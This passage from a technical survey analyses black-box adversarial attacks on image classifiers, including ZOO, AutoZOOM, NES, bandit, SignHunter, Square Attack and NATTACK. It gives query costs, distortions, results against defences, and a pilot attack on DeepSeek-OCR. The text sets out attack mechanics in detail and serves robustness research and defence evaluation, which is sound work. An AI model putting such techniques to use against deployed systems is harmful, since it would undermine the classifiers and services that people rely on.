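| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 100% | 0.180 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.380 | 0.16 |
| ZOO-Adam | 100% | 0.200 | 3.43 | 96.8% | 0.399 | 3.95 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 0.236 | 4.41 | 97.0% | 0.542 | 4.40 |
| Substitute, Carlini–Wagner | 25.3% | 2.971 | 0.47 | 5.3% | 5.744 | 0.49 |
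| Substitute, FGSM | 76.1% | – | under 0.01 | 11.5% | – | under 0.01 |

The times are averages per attack and exclude training the substitute model, which took 6.16 minutes for MNIST and 7.81 minutes for CIFAR-10. The tables list no L2 distance for FGSM because it works under an L∞ limit.

### What the attacker loses without exact gradients

On MNIST, ZOO-Adam's distortions are within about 1 per cent of those from the white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, they are 11 per cent larger for untargeted attacks and 5 per cent larger for targeted ones. Despite their rounding errors, the slope estimates were evidently accurate enough for ZOO to cross the class boundary with little extra distortion.

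For targeted attacks on MNIST, ZOO-Adam has a slightly smaller average distance than the white-box attack, 1.987 against 2.007, but it may not have found closer images. ZOO-Adam failed in about ten of the 900 attacks, probably ones that need large changes. If the averages cover only successful attacks, leaving out ten cases with a mean distance of about 3.7 would explain the whole difference.

ZOO-Newton gained nothing visible from measuring curvature. It compared most clearly badly with ZOO-Adam in the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where its average distortion was 0.542, 36 per cent more than ZOO-Adam's 0.399. Its success rate there was 97.0 per cent against 96.8, a difference of about two attacks out of 900. On MNIST the two versions succeeded equally often, and ZOO-Newton's distortions were 1 to 4 per cent larger. It was also slower in all four settings. A poor result is expected on ReLU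 networks, because their attack loss has almost no curvature to measure. However, the update size of 0.01 may also have held ZOO-Newton back, and the tests don't show how it would do with a better setting.

The substitute attacks did much worse, but the comparison somewhat overstates ZOO's advantage. With $\kappa=20$, the Carlini–Wagner attack must fool the substitute by a wide margin, which increases the distortion by design. Papernot and colleagues had also got far better results from FGSM on a locally trained MNIST network. They used a substitute with the target's architecture, six rounds of enlargement and the same $\epsilon$ of 0.4, and the target misclassified 75.7 per cent of their images, against 40.6 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test. The two target networks differed, but a gap this wide suggests that a better-tuned substitute would have narrowed ZOO's lead in untargeted attacks.

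The substitute-model attack's only fairly high success rate, 76.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, required very large changes to the images. At $\epsilon=0.4$, FGSM can shift every colour value by 40 per cent of its range, an L2 distance of up to 22. ZOO-Adam succeeded on every image with an average L2 distance of 0.2.

### From iterations to queries

Chen and colleagues reported iterations and minutes but not query counts, so the figures in the next table are calculated. One ZOO-Adam iteration takes 256 queries, and *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) gives the same number. The last two rows cover attacks on Inception-v3, described below.

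| Experiment | Iteration limit | Queries per value of $c$ | Values of $c$ | Maximum per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 768,000 | 9 | 6.9 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 256,000 | 9 | 2.3 million |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 1,500 | 384,000 | 1 | 384,000 |
| Inception-v3, one hard target | 20,000 | 5.1 million | 1 | 5.1 million |

The first two rows are upper limits, and many attacks would have used fewer queries because a run ended early when the loss stopped falling. An attacker who doesn't care about distortion can also stop at the first misclassification, which came after 13,000 to 36,000 queries on average in Tu and colleagues' later runs of ZOO on MNIST. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) soon reported in *GenAttack* that their attack used over 2,000 times fewer queries than ZOO on both small datasets.

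The white-box attack needs at most 1,000 forward and backward passes through the network for each value of $c$. At the iteration limits, ZOO therefore evaluates the network 768 times as often on MNIST and 256 times as often on CIFAR-10. The difference in running time is much smaller, because a graphics card can process 256 small images together. ZOO-Adam took only about three times as long as the white-box attack on MNIST, and 17 to 25 times as long on CIFAR-10. A remote service, however, may charge for each image separately.

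The substitute attack looks much better than ZOO on query count. By Papernot and colleagues' formula, 150 starting images and five rounds need $150\times2^5=4{,}800$ queries. The attacker makes these only once, while ZOO needs new queries for every image. However, ZOO succeeds almost every time, with a small distortion. The small-image tests support Chen and colleagues' claim to match a white-box attack on distortion and success rate, but not on the number of times the attacker has to query the network. The tests also cover only two undefended networks, both small even by 2017 standards.

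### Three devices for large images

Inception-v3 has 87 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 network. Chen and colleagues added three devices to make the attack feasible.

The first is a smaller attack space. The attacker optimises a small noise image $y$, for example 32 × 32 × 3, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph before adding it. If $D$ stands for the enlargement, the problem becomes

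$$\text{minimise}\quad \|D(y)\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x_0+D(y),t)$$

The photograph $x_0$ keeps its full resolution. Only the noise is coarse, and Chen and colleagues enlarge it to the photograph's size by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between known values with evenly spaced ones. In a single row, noise values of 0 and 0.04 might become 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The attack space now has 3,072 variables instead of 268,203, so ZOO can visit all of them in 24 iterations (6,144 queries) instead of about 2,095 iterations.

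Coarse noise also makes the slopes easier to measure. Raising one variable of a 32 × 32 image raises a patch of roughly 350 inputs in the enlarged version, with weights that add up to about 87. If all the inputs in the patch have the same slope, the loss changes 87 times as much as it would for a single input. If their slopes are unrelated, the typical change is still about six times as large. The rounding error in the loss stays the same, so it distorts the measured slope less.

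A drawback of the small attack space is that the noise can't contain fine detail. The enlargement blends values over nine or ten pixels, so an attack that depends on raising one pixel and lowering its neighbour is impossible. For some images, the space may contain no adversarial example with a reasonable distortion.

Staged growth, which Chen and colleagues call a hierarchical attack, deals with this problem. The attacker begins with 32 × 32 × 3 variables and continues until the loss has nearly stopped falling, then enlarges the noise found so far to 64 × 64 × 3 and continues the search with four times as many variables. The early stages find the broad pattern while there are fewer variables to search, so the later ones only have to add detail. In the code that Chen and colleagues released, the sizes and timing of the stages are set in a source file, which users must edit to change the schedule.

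The last device, importance sampling, determines which variables to measure. Pixels near the main object usually matter more than pixels in the corners, and the noise from earlier iterations indicates which pixels matter. Chen and colleagues divide the image into 8 × 8 regions, find the largest change in each region, and sample variables in proportion to it. A region whose largest change is 0.04 gets four times as many measurements as one whose largest change is 0.01. They update the sampling probabilities as the attack proceeds.

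In these experiments, ZOO runs without importance sampling in the smallest attack space, where the attacker can search everywhere. Starting with a thorough, uniform search also makes the attack less likely to neglect a useful region because of an early accident. Importance sampling gives more updates to regions with large changes, which then tend to change even more, so such an accident could keep the search away from other regions for a long time.

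### Untargeted attacks on Inception-v3

Chen and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet photographs, again skipping any that the network already misclassified. They used only the smallest attack space, without enlarging it in stages, and limited each attack to 1,500 iterations, about 20 minutes on their graphics card. A binary search for $c$ would have taken too long, so they fixed $c$ at 10.

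ZOO-Adam succeeded on 88.9 per cent of the images, and the white-box attack succeeded on all of them. ZOO-Adam's average L2 distance was 1.199, which is 3.2 times the white-box attack's 0.373. If ZOO's average excludes the images it failed on, which are probably harder, the real gap is wider. Both distances are small for images of this size. Spread evenly, a distance of 1.199 changes each input by 0.0023, just over half a level in an 8-bit file, and Chen and colleagues describe the altered photographs as visually indistinguishable from the originals.

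The low number of queries is the more impressive part of this result. Each attack used at most 384,000 queries, fewer than the 536,406 needed to estimate the full gradient for a single step.

The extra distortion could come from the coarse noise or from stopping after 1,500 iterations. Chen and colleagues expected longer runs to improve both the success rate and the distortion, but they did not test how much of the distortion came from the attack space. They could have measured this by restricting a white-box attack to the same 3,072 variables, since backpropagation also works through the enlargement.

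The ZOO paper reports no substitute attack on Inception-v3. It describes such an attack as impractical because the substitute would need a similarly large network and a vast number of labelled images.

### From bagel to grand piano

For a targeted attack on Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues chose a single photograph of a bagel because it was difficult. The untargeted attack in the 32 × 32 × 3 space had failed on it. The network gave "bagel" a score of 97.0 per cent, followed by "guillotine" with 1.15 per cent and "pretzel" with 0.07 per cent. The target was "grand piano", which started at 0.0006 per cent.

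In logarithms, the gap between bagel and grand piano is about 12, so with $c=10$ the total loss starts near 120. The attack then had to find its way down in three stages (the queries and visits are arithmetic, and the visits assume uniform sampling):

| Iterations | Attack space | Variables | Queries | Visits per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 512,000 | 83 |
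| 2,001 to 10,000 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 2,048,000 | 83 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 2,560,000 | 26 |

"Grand piano" first became the top class at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. ZOO used the remaining iterations to reduce the distance. The whole run took about 260 minutes. At the commercial price that Ilyas and colleagues quote, $2.40 per thousand queries, the first success would have cost over $9,000.

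The final L2 distance was 3.425. Spread evenly, that would be a change of 0.0066 per input value, less than two levels in an 8-bit image. Chen and colleagues found the noise almost invisible. They did not report a white-box attack on the same photograph, so we cannot tell how much smaller the change could have been.

The network's new answer also had low confidence. "Grand piano" had the highest score, at just over 0.6 per cent, while "bagel" had fallen to about 0.6 per cent. The rest of the score must therefore have been spread over more than 160 other classes. This low confidence is a consequence of setting $\kappa=0$. A system that ignored low-confidence answers would have rejected this one, and an attacker who wanted a high-confidence "grand piano" would have needed a larger $\kappa$ and probably more queries.

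Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack with one technique removed at a time:

| Version | First success (iteration) | Final L2 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.425 | 11.735 |
| Without staged growth | none | – | 62.439 |
| Without importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.635 | 13.216 |
| Without the Adam reset | 15,227 | 3.479 | 12.111 |

The attack succeeded only with staged growth. Without it, the loss had fallen only to about half its starting value after 20,000 iterations, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the size of the attack space. With 49,152 variables from the beginning, the attack would visit each variable about five times in 2,000 iterations, whereas the first stage of the full attack visited each of its variables 83 times.

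With importance sampling, the attack first succeeded 2,176 iterations earlier, using about 557,000 (12.5 per cent) fewer queries. The final distance was 6 per cent smaller, but part of this gain must come from the earlier success, which left more iterations for reducing the distance.

The Adam reset only takes effect after the first success, so the versions with and without it reach that point at the same iteration. It is meant to clear out-of-date slopes that still push the image towards "grand piano". ZOO could visit each variable only about 12 times on average in the remaining 4,773 iterations, so without a reset the old slopes would have affected much of this final phase. Even so, the reset made little difference to the final distance.

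All these comparisons rest on one photograph and one target, and apparently on one run of each version. ZOO picks its variables at random, so the first success might have come hundreds of iterations earlier or later in another run. The failure without staged growth is too large to attribute to chance, but the benefits of importance sampling and the reset could easily differ for other images. The bagel was also harder than most. When Tu and colleagues later gave ZOO 50 ImageNet photographs with random targets, it reached the target in 76 per cent of cases with the attack space kept at about 3,000 variables.

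## Experiments with fewer queries: random directions and random search

In the test on those 50 ImageNet photographs, Tu and colleagues' own attack, AutoZOOM, reached the target class for every image. It needed about 14,000 queries on average, against 2.2 million for ZOO. Later attacks averaged only one or two thousand queries on ImageNet, though for an easier task. Most of them save queries by changing many pixels at once, which makes the gradient estimate less precise, increases distortion, or does both.

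### Two queries per step

AutoZOOM keeps ZOO's loss, Adam rule and small attack space but estimates the gradient differently. It moves all the variables along a single random direction and compares the new loss with the old one, which takes two queries instead of ZOO's 256 per batch. One estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, but Adam's running averages combine many of them.

Tu and colleagues also work out how to scale the estimate. An unbiased estimate from one direction is far longer than the gradient, so they shrink it until its error is about as long as the gradient. This scaling probably matters little in their experiments, because a constant factor cancels in the Adam rule.

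All the attacks in their ImageNet test searched about 3,000 variables:

| Attack on Inception-v3, random targets | Success | Mean queries to first success | Per-pixel L2 distortion at first success (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 | 4.25 |
| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 17.2 |
| AutoZOOM, bilinear enlargement | 100% | 14,229 | 12.6 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 13.6 |

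The fairest comparison is between the first and third rows, because both attacks enlarge their noise by bilinear interpolation. ZOO used 2.2 million queries over about 8,700 iterations, and AutoZOOM used 14,229 over about 7,100. So a step along a random direction achieved at least as much as a ZOO step, with 2 queries instead of 256. ZOO estimates slopes much more accurately, but it changes only 128 of the 3,000 variables per iteration, while AutoZOOM changes all of them.

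On MNIST the attack space has only 196 variables, so ZOO changes most of them in each iteration. When both attacks started from $c=10$, ZOO needed about 52 iterations and AutoZOOM needed 306, but AutoZOOM used 22 times fewer queries (612 against 13,325).

On ImageNet, ZOO stopped after 20,000 iterations, or 5.1 million queries, and AutoZOOM stopped after 100,000 iterations, or 200,000 queries if it never succeeded. More iterations might have raised ZOO's success rate, but they would also have raised its average query count.

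AutoZOOM's drawback is its distortion, which was about three times ZOO's at the first success. Some of this gap arises because ZOO's average leaves out the quarter of the photographs on which it failed, and those were probably the hard ones. Both attacks also multiply $c$ by ten after every 1,000 iterations without a success, so in a long run the distance soon has very little weight in the objective.

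After the first success, AutoZOOM averages several directions per step to reduce the extra distortion, and the benefit levels off at four. Tu and colleagues found that AutoZOOM with bilinear enlargement needed 15,064 queries to reach a distortion of 20 × 10⁻⁵, while ZOO needed 2.3 million. But AutoZOOM's average distortion is already below that threshold at the first success, so these counts don't show how many queries it would need to match ZOO's 4.25 × 10⁻⁵.

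An autoencoder is a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. The attacker trains one on unlabelled images, without querying the classifier, and uses the half that rebuilds images to turn a small code into full-size noise. This reduced ZOO's queries by 29 per cent but quadrupled the distortion. It reduced AutoZOOM's queries on ImageNet by only 5 per cent, and Tu and colleagues recommend plain bilinear enlargement as more practical.

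When AutoZOOM ran on all the pixels instead of a smaller attack space, it didn't succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smaller space saved 35 to 40 per cent of the queries.

The largest query savings reported for AutoZOOM on small images come partly from comparing runs with different values of $c$. The 98.6 per cent saving on MNIST compares AutoZOOM at $c=10$ with ZOO at $c=0.1$, but raising $c$ to 10 reduces ZOO's own queries by 63 per cent. With both at 10, AutoZOOM saves 96 per cent. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 gives 10,015 queries for ZOO, 624 for AutoZOOM with bilinear enlargement and 259 for AutoZOOM with an autoencoder. Distortion is 13 per cent higher than ZOO's with bilinear enlargement and 43 per cent higher with the autoencoder.

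### NES and the bandit method

NES also moves every pixel along random directions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* that it only caps the L∞ distance from the original image and doesn't try to make any distance small. This saves queries, because the attacker can stop at the first misclassification instead of searching for a closer image.

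NES discards its gradient estimate after each step. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues found that the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees). The discarded estimate would therefore be a good first guess at the next gradient.

Their bandit method keeps a running guess $v$ and corrects it a little at each step. (The name comes from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns the payoff only of the move actually played.) The attacker draws a random direction $u$, submits two images, and updates the guess:

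$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,\frac{L(x+h(v+\delta u))-L(x+h(v-\delta u))}{h\delta}\,u$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, which the attacker wants to raise, and $\delta$ sets how far the two images are from the current guess. If the loss is higher on the side of $u$, the guess shifts towards $u$; otherwise it shifts away. The attack then moves the image a step along $v$ and carries $v$ over to the new image. This version is for an L2 limit; under an L∞ limit, a multiplicative update keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1.

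The second way to reduce queries relies on neighbouring pixels tending to have similar slopes. Ilyas and colleagues averaged true gradients over square tiles and found that the averaged gradient still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the original, even for large tiles. Estimating one value per tile of $k\times k$ pixels divides the number of unknowns by $k^2$. With tiles six pixels wide, an attacker on Inception-v3 would have about 7,500 values to estimate instead of 268,203.

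They tested both ideas on 10,000 ImageNet images with untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 and a cap of 10,000 queries:

| Limit | Attack | Failures | Mean queries, all successes | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| L∞ | Bandit, earlier gradients only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| L∞ | Bandit, earlier gradients and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
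| L2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| L2 | Bandit, earlier gradients only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| L2 | Bandit, earlier gradients and tiles | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

The second row shows why a mean taken only over successes can mislead. Reusing gradients halves the failures under the L∞ limit, but the mean number of queries rises slightly because the attack succeeds on harder images, which need more queries. On the images where NES also succeeds, reusing gradients takes 30 per cent fewer queries.

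With both ideas, the attack fails about a fifth as often as NES under the L∞ limit and a little under half as often under the L2 limit. On the shared images, it needs 2.5 times fewer queries under L∞ and 2.9 times fewer under L2. The text of *Prior Convictions* gives larger factors in places, including a fivefold saving under L2, but its table does not support these larger factors.

The bandit method loses some precision because its guess at the gradient lags behind when the gradient changes direction quickly, and can't contain detail finer than a tile. The method also has several settings, which Ilyas and colleagues chose by grid search, as they did for NES. An attacker without a similar network to practise on would have to use extra queries for that search, and the table doesn't include them.

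### Searching for signs

SignHunter, the attack of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, estimates only the sign of the slope for each pixel. It starts from a random pattern of plus and minus signs, moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of its sign, and measures the loss. It then flips all the signs and keeps the flip unless the result is worse. It does the same for the first half of the pixels, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single pixels. Each trial takes one query.

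Suppose all slopes have the same size and the starting pattern is right in the first half of the image and wrong in the second. SignHunter then finds every sign in at most three trials, while an attacker who flips one pixel at a time needs $n+1$ queries.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete search does at least as well as FGSM if finite differences approximate the slopes well. By their formula, though, a complete search takes about a million trials on Inception-v3. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the search only gets down to groups of about 65 inputs.

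A rough calculation shows why that can be enough. If the loss is linear and its slopes all have the same size, a random pattern of signs for a group of 65 inputs is almost never exactly half right. The trial selects either the pattern or its opposite, whichever has more correct signs. About 55 per cent of all signs are then correct, which gives a tenth of the effect of an exact FGSM step.

Under the same assumptions, SignHunter with 200 queries improves the loss by about $4{,}100\,\epsilon s$, the same amount as 100 random directions, so any advantage over NES must come from something else. One possible source is that SignHunter keeps every accepted flip during a pass, while NES starts over at each step. Another is that SignHunter groups consecutive inputs, which often lie close together in the image and have similar slopes. This grouping may use the same regularity as the bandit method's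 tiles, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say their attack needs no prior knowledge about images.

They report that, with 10,000 queries per attempt, SignHunter fails 3.8 times less often than the best earlier attacks combined and uses 2.5 times fewer queries. These figures are averages over MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and over both kinds of limit, so they don't measure the gain on large images alone. On MNIST, SignHunter fooled a standard network after 12 queries on average. Unlike the bandit method, it needs no tuning.

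The drawback is a large L2 distance, because every pixel moves by the full step. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the perturbation of an Inception-v3 image has length $0.05\sqrt{268{,}203}$, or about 26, compared with an average of 1.2 for ZOO-Adam's untargeted attacks on the same network.

### Random squares

Square Attack changes one randomly placed square at a time instead of following a fixed order of groups. The attacker sets each colour channel inside the square to the top or bottom of the permitted range and submits the result. If the attack loss has fallen, the attacker keeps the change; otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another square. This requires no difference step or slope estimate. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on.

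This suits a fixed L∞ limit because, if the loss is linear, the most effective perturbation within the limit moves every input by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, as FGSM does. The attacker then needs to try only two values per input, and can choose between them without knowing how steep the slope is. Square-shaped changes help because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so the effects of changing them together add up.

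The changes are also easy to measure. Switching one colour channel of a 10 × 10 square from $-0.05$ to $+0.05$ moves 100 inputs by 0.1 each, whereas ZOO compares images that differ by 0.0002 in one input. If all the slopes are equal, the square changes the loss 50,000 times as much, so rounding error hardly matters.

The sizes of the slopes matter again when the attacker wants the smallest possible perturbation. If one pixel out of 100 has a slope of 10 and the other 99 have a slope of 0.1, changing the value of every pixel by the same amount changes a linear loss by 1.99 per unit of L2 distance. Changing each pixel in proportion to its slope changes the loss by 10.05 per unit, so the same effect needs about a fifth of the distance. An attacker can find those proportions by estimating slopes but not by comparing signs. Random trials also become inefficient near the smallest successful perturbation,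 because most changes there either make the perturbation larger or undo the misclassification.

Suya and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that gradient estimation does better at minimising the perturbation of a deep network's input, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better under a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, especially an L∞ limit. They regard efficient random search as the state of the art for attacks within such a limit when the classifier returns all its scores.

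Zhao and colleagues minimise the L2 distance while keeping the L∞ distance under a ceiling. Their attack keeps two copies of the perturbation. A formula shrinks the first copy and holds it within the ceiling, which takes no queries because the attacker can compute distances without the classifier. The second copy is updated with gradient estimates to lower the attack loss, and a penalty pulls the copies together. Each estimate uses one-sided differences along 20 random directions and takes 21 queries, whereas NES would take 40 for the same number of directions. However, one-sided differences don't cancel the error from curvature as symmetric differences do.

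### Numbers from different tests

The average query counts for AutoZOOM (13,525), the bandit method (1,117) and SignHunter (12) come from different tasks, so the decrease does not measure progress between the methods. AutoZOOM aimed for one random class out of a thousand while also penalising distance. The bandit method needed only a wrong answer within a fixed distance limit. SignHunter also needed only a wrong answer, and its figure comes from MNIST, which has 784 inputs and ten classes. AutoZOOM averaged 510 queries on MNIST, but for targeted attacks.

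The query caps also differ. With a cap of 10,000 queries, an image that would have needed 50,000 counts as a failure and is excluded from the mean. AutoZOOM could use up to 200,000 queries. Its mean is also taken over only 50 images, compared with more than 9,500 successes for the bandit method.

The comparisons within each study are sounder. Tu and colleagues tested ZOO and AutoZOOM with the same loss, attack space and images, and Ilyas and colleagues tested NES and the bandit method with the same images and query cap. But multiplying the gains from the two studies would not give a meaningful estimate of the improvement from ZOO to the bandit method.

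Attackers may also start with different knowledge. Some newer hybrid attacks use a substitute network to choose a starting image or promising directions, then refine the result with queries. When Suya and colleagues gave the same help to an older attack that had lost to one of these hybrids, the newer attack was no longer better. They object to surveys that rank attacks by results obtained under incompatible conditions, and they published code for running attacks in the same environment.

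### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on random directions tries to get more out of each query by reducing the variance of the estimate. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, borrow two techniques from reinforcement learning for ZoAR, the gradient-only method compared with ZoVH. The first reuses old queries, as ZoVH does. The second concerns the value the attacker subtracts from each loss.

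A one-sided difference subtracts the loss of the current image. Subtracting any other constant would give the same estimate on average, because the random directions average to zero, but some constants make the estimate less noisy. ZoAR subtracts the mean of the stored losses. On a linear loss the two values would be nearly equal, so a large benefit from using the mean would suggest that the loss curves noticeably over the sampled images.

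Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, with two variants of the Adam rule, and averaged five runs:

| Method | Iterations to success, ZO-AdaMM rule | Iterations to success, R-AdaZO rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random directions | 6,530 ± 1,270 | 2,330 ± 540 |
| ZoAR, new baseline only | 3,260 ± 800 | 1,240 ± 100 |
| ZoAR, with query reuse | 1,100 ± 280 | 856 ± 220 |

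The headline gain of 5.9 times comes from the first column, where plain random directions do especially badly. Changing the update rule alone makes the plain method 2.8 times faster. With the better rule, ZoAR's gain is 2.7 times, including a factor of 1.9 from the new baseline.

These figures count iterations, so the ratios apply to queries only if every method makes the same number of new queries per iteration. It's also unclear how well reusing queries would work on large images, because the part of Qiu and colleagues' error bound that comes from outdated queries grows with the square of the number of variables.

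*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies random directions to a much harder target. DeepSeek-OCR reads a picture of a page and returns its text without scores, so the attacker has to build a loss from the text itself. The paper bases the loss on the similarity between the returned text and the original transcription, measured from 0 to 1. Each step uses four random directions, and an attack makes at most 181 queries per page.

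They chose random directions over single coordinates because a full coordinate-wise gradient would take 6.3 million queries per step for a colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. But they didn't test updating small batches of coordinates, as in ZOO, which avoids needing so many queries per step. Their attack still depends on image size, even though each step takes few queries, because four directions give very little information about a gradient with three million entries.

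Sun and colleagues defined success in their pilot as a similarity of 0.05, but none of the nine pages fell that low with an L∞ limit of 8/255. On a separate demonstration page, the system got stuck in a loop and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, with a similarity of 0.057. In the targeted trials, the attack never produced the target text. The researchers had not yet compared the attack with SPSA, random noise and plain JPEG damage, so we can't tell from the pilot how much of the disruption came from following estimated gradients.

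## Experiments on defended networks with rough losses

Most of the attacks described so far ran on undefended classifiers, whose losses are smooth enough for a small difference step to work. Many defences make the loss rougher, sometimes on purpose. In theory, ZOO's step of 0.0001 should then fail, while comparisons between more distant images should still work. The experiments below mostly fit this prediction, but none varies only the difference step.

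### Four attacks on the same defences

Li and colleagues ran NATTACK and several rival attacks on 13 defences published in 2018 or 2019 and on two undefended networks. They used each defence's original dataset and distance limit. Nine of the defences protect CIFAR-10 classifiers and four protect ImageNet classifiers. For most defences, the limit was an L∞ distance of 0.031, about eight levels in an 8-bit image. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct label to any wrong one.

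They use BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) as the white-box baseline. Athalye and colleagues introduced it for defences with a step that backpropagation cannot pass through. The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get the loss, but replaces that step with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. For instance, if the defence cleans up an image before classifying it, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the cleaning step returned the image unchanged. On an undefended network there is nothing to replace, so the attacker uses the ordinary gradient.

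The success rates, in per cent, include these:

| Network | Dataset | ZOO | NES | NATTACK | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16.9 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 46.9 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 91.2 | 76.1 |
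| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 68.4 | 97.7 | 85.0 |
| Adversarial training with a perturbation generator | CIFAR-10 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| Undefended Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 62.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 6.7 | 45.9 | 96.5 | 100 |

ZOO almost always fools the undefended CIFAR-10 network. It never succeeds against thermometer encoding and rarely against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off randomly chosen neurons each time the network runs. NES also uses loss differences, but its success rate is hardly different against either defence than against the undefended network.

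On ImageNet, the defence accounts for only part of ZOO's failure. Random resizing and padding reduces ZOO's success rate to 6.7 per cent, but the rate was only 62.1 per cent on the undefended network, even though Li and colleagues enlarged the attack space in stages, as Chen and colleagues had done. ZOO also minimises L2 distance, while this test counts success under an L∞ limit. Changing a few pixels by a large amount can break that limit even when the L2 distance is small, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they kept ZOO within it. The mismatch can't matter much on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, where ZOO succeeded on 99.3 per cent of images, but it may matter more when an attack needs a larger change.

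ZOO beats BPDA on two defences, both variants of adversarial training. The cascade version trains one network on ordinary images and images from one-step attacks, then trains a second with additional images made by iterative attacks on the first. In the other defence, a separate network learns to generate the perturbations used in training. Both results suggest that BPDA was a weak test of these defences. But for the cascade defence, BPDA's success rate of 85.0 per cent comes from Athalye and colleagues' earlier paper, so the two attacks may not have faced the same images under the same conditions. The other result is more convincing, because Li and colleagues ran both attacks. BPDA succeeded on 48.9 per cent of images, ZOO on 76.4 and NATTACK on 98.3, so anyone who had tested this defence only with BPDA would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

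### Why thermometer encoding stops ZOO

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, each showing whether the pixel exceeds a particular threshold. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, pixels of 0.6 and 0.7 both become 1100, while a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1110. The network receives only the code, so a change that crosses no threshold does not affect the scores.

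A calculation suggests why ZOO's success rate was exactly zero. Suppose the code has 16 levels, with thresholds at multiples of 1/16. The pixels of an 8-bit image are multiples of 1/255, and all of these values except pure white are at least 0.00024 from a threshold. ZOO raises and lowers a pixel by 0.0001, which is too little to reach a threshold. (On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues took this step in the variable $w$, which moves the pixel by at most 0.00005.) The raised and lowered images therefore have the same code and the same scores, so every measured slope is zero and ZOO never updates the image.

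The calculation assumes Chen and colleagues' difference step, since Li and colleagues don't report the one they used for ZOO. A step of 0.031 would avoid the problem. The interval between the two test images would then be 0.062 wide, almost the full distance between thresholds, so it would contain a threshold for about 99 per cent of pixel values.

NES can leave a plateau even with a fairly small step. Each random direction changes thousands of pixels, and some of them are likely to cross a threshold and change the loss. The attacker multiplies this change in the loss by the whole direction, so every pixel gets a non-zero estimate, and PGD moves every pixel by the same amount in its estimated direction. That direction is random for pixels that crossed no threshold, but the image still leaves the plateau. ZOO, by contrast, does not change a pixel when its measured slope is zero.

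### How NATTACK optimises a distribution

NATTACK keeps track of the centre $\mu$ of a cloud of candidate images instead of a single adversarial image. In the standard setting, each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 300 random points around the centre, $z_i=\mu+\sigma\epsilon_i$, where the entries of $\epsilon_i$ are Gaussian and $\sigma=0.1$.
2. Turn each point into an image with $(1+\tanh z_i)/2$, then clip its difference from the original so that it stays within the distance limit. On ImageNet the points have 32 × 32 × 3 entries, and the attacker enlarges them to full size.
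3. Query the classifier with every image and compute the attack loss, which is the same difference of logarithms as in ZOO.
4. Subtract the average of the 300 losses from each, divide by their standard deviation to get $\hat f_i$, and move the centre:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\frac{\eta}{300\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\hat f_i\,\epsilon_i$$

With one variable and two samples, at +0.1 and −0.1 from the centre, losses of 3 and 1 become +1 and −1 after rescaling. If the update size is Li and colleagues' 0.008 and 2 replaces 300 in the formula, the centre moves by −0.08, towards the sample with the lower loss. Losses of 3,000 and 1,000 would move it by the same amount.

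The test images are far apart. For a mid-grey pixel, $\sigma=0.1$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the pixel value, above the usual limit of 0.031 on the change. In the first iteration, clipping therefore puts over half of such pixels exactly at the limit, which is about 300 times ZOO's step. Neither the thresholds of thermometer encoding nor fine ripples in the loss would hide a trend over that distance.

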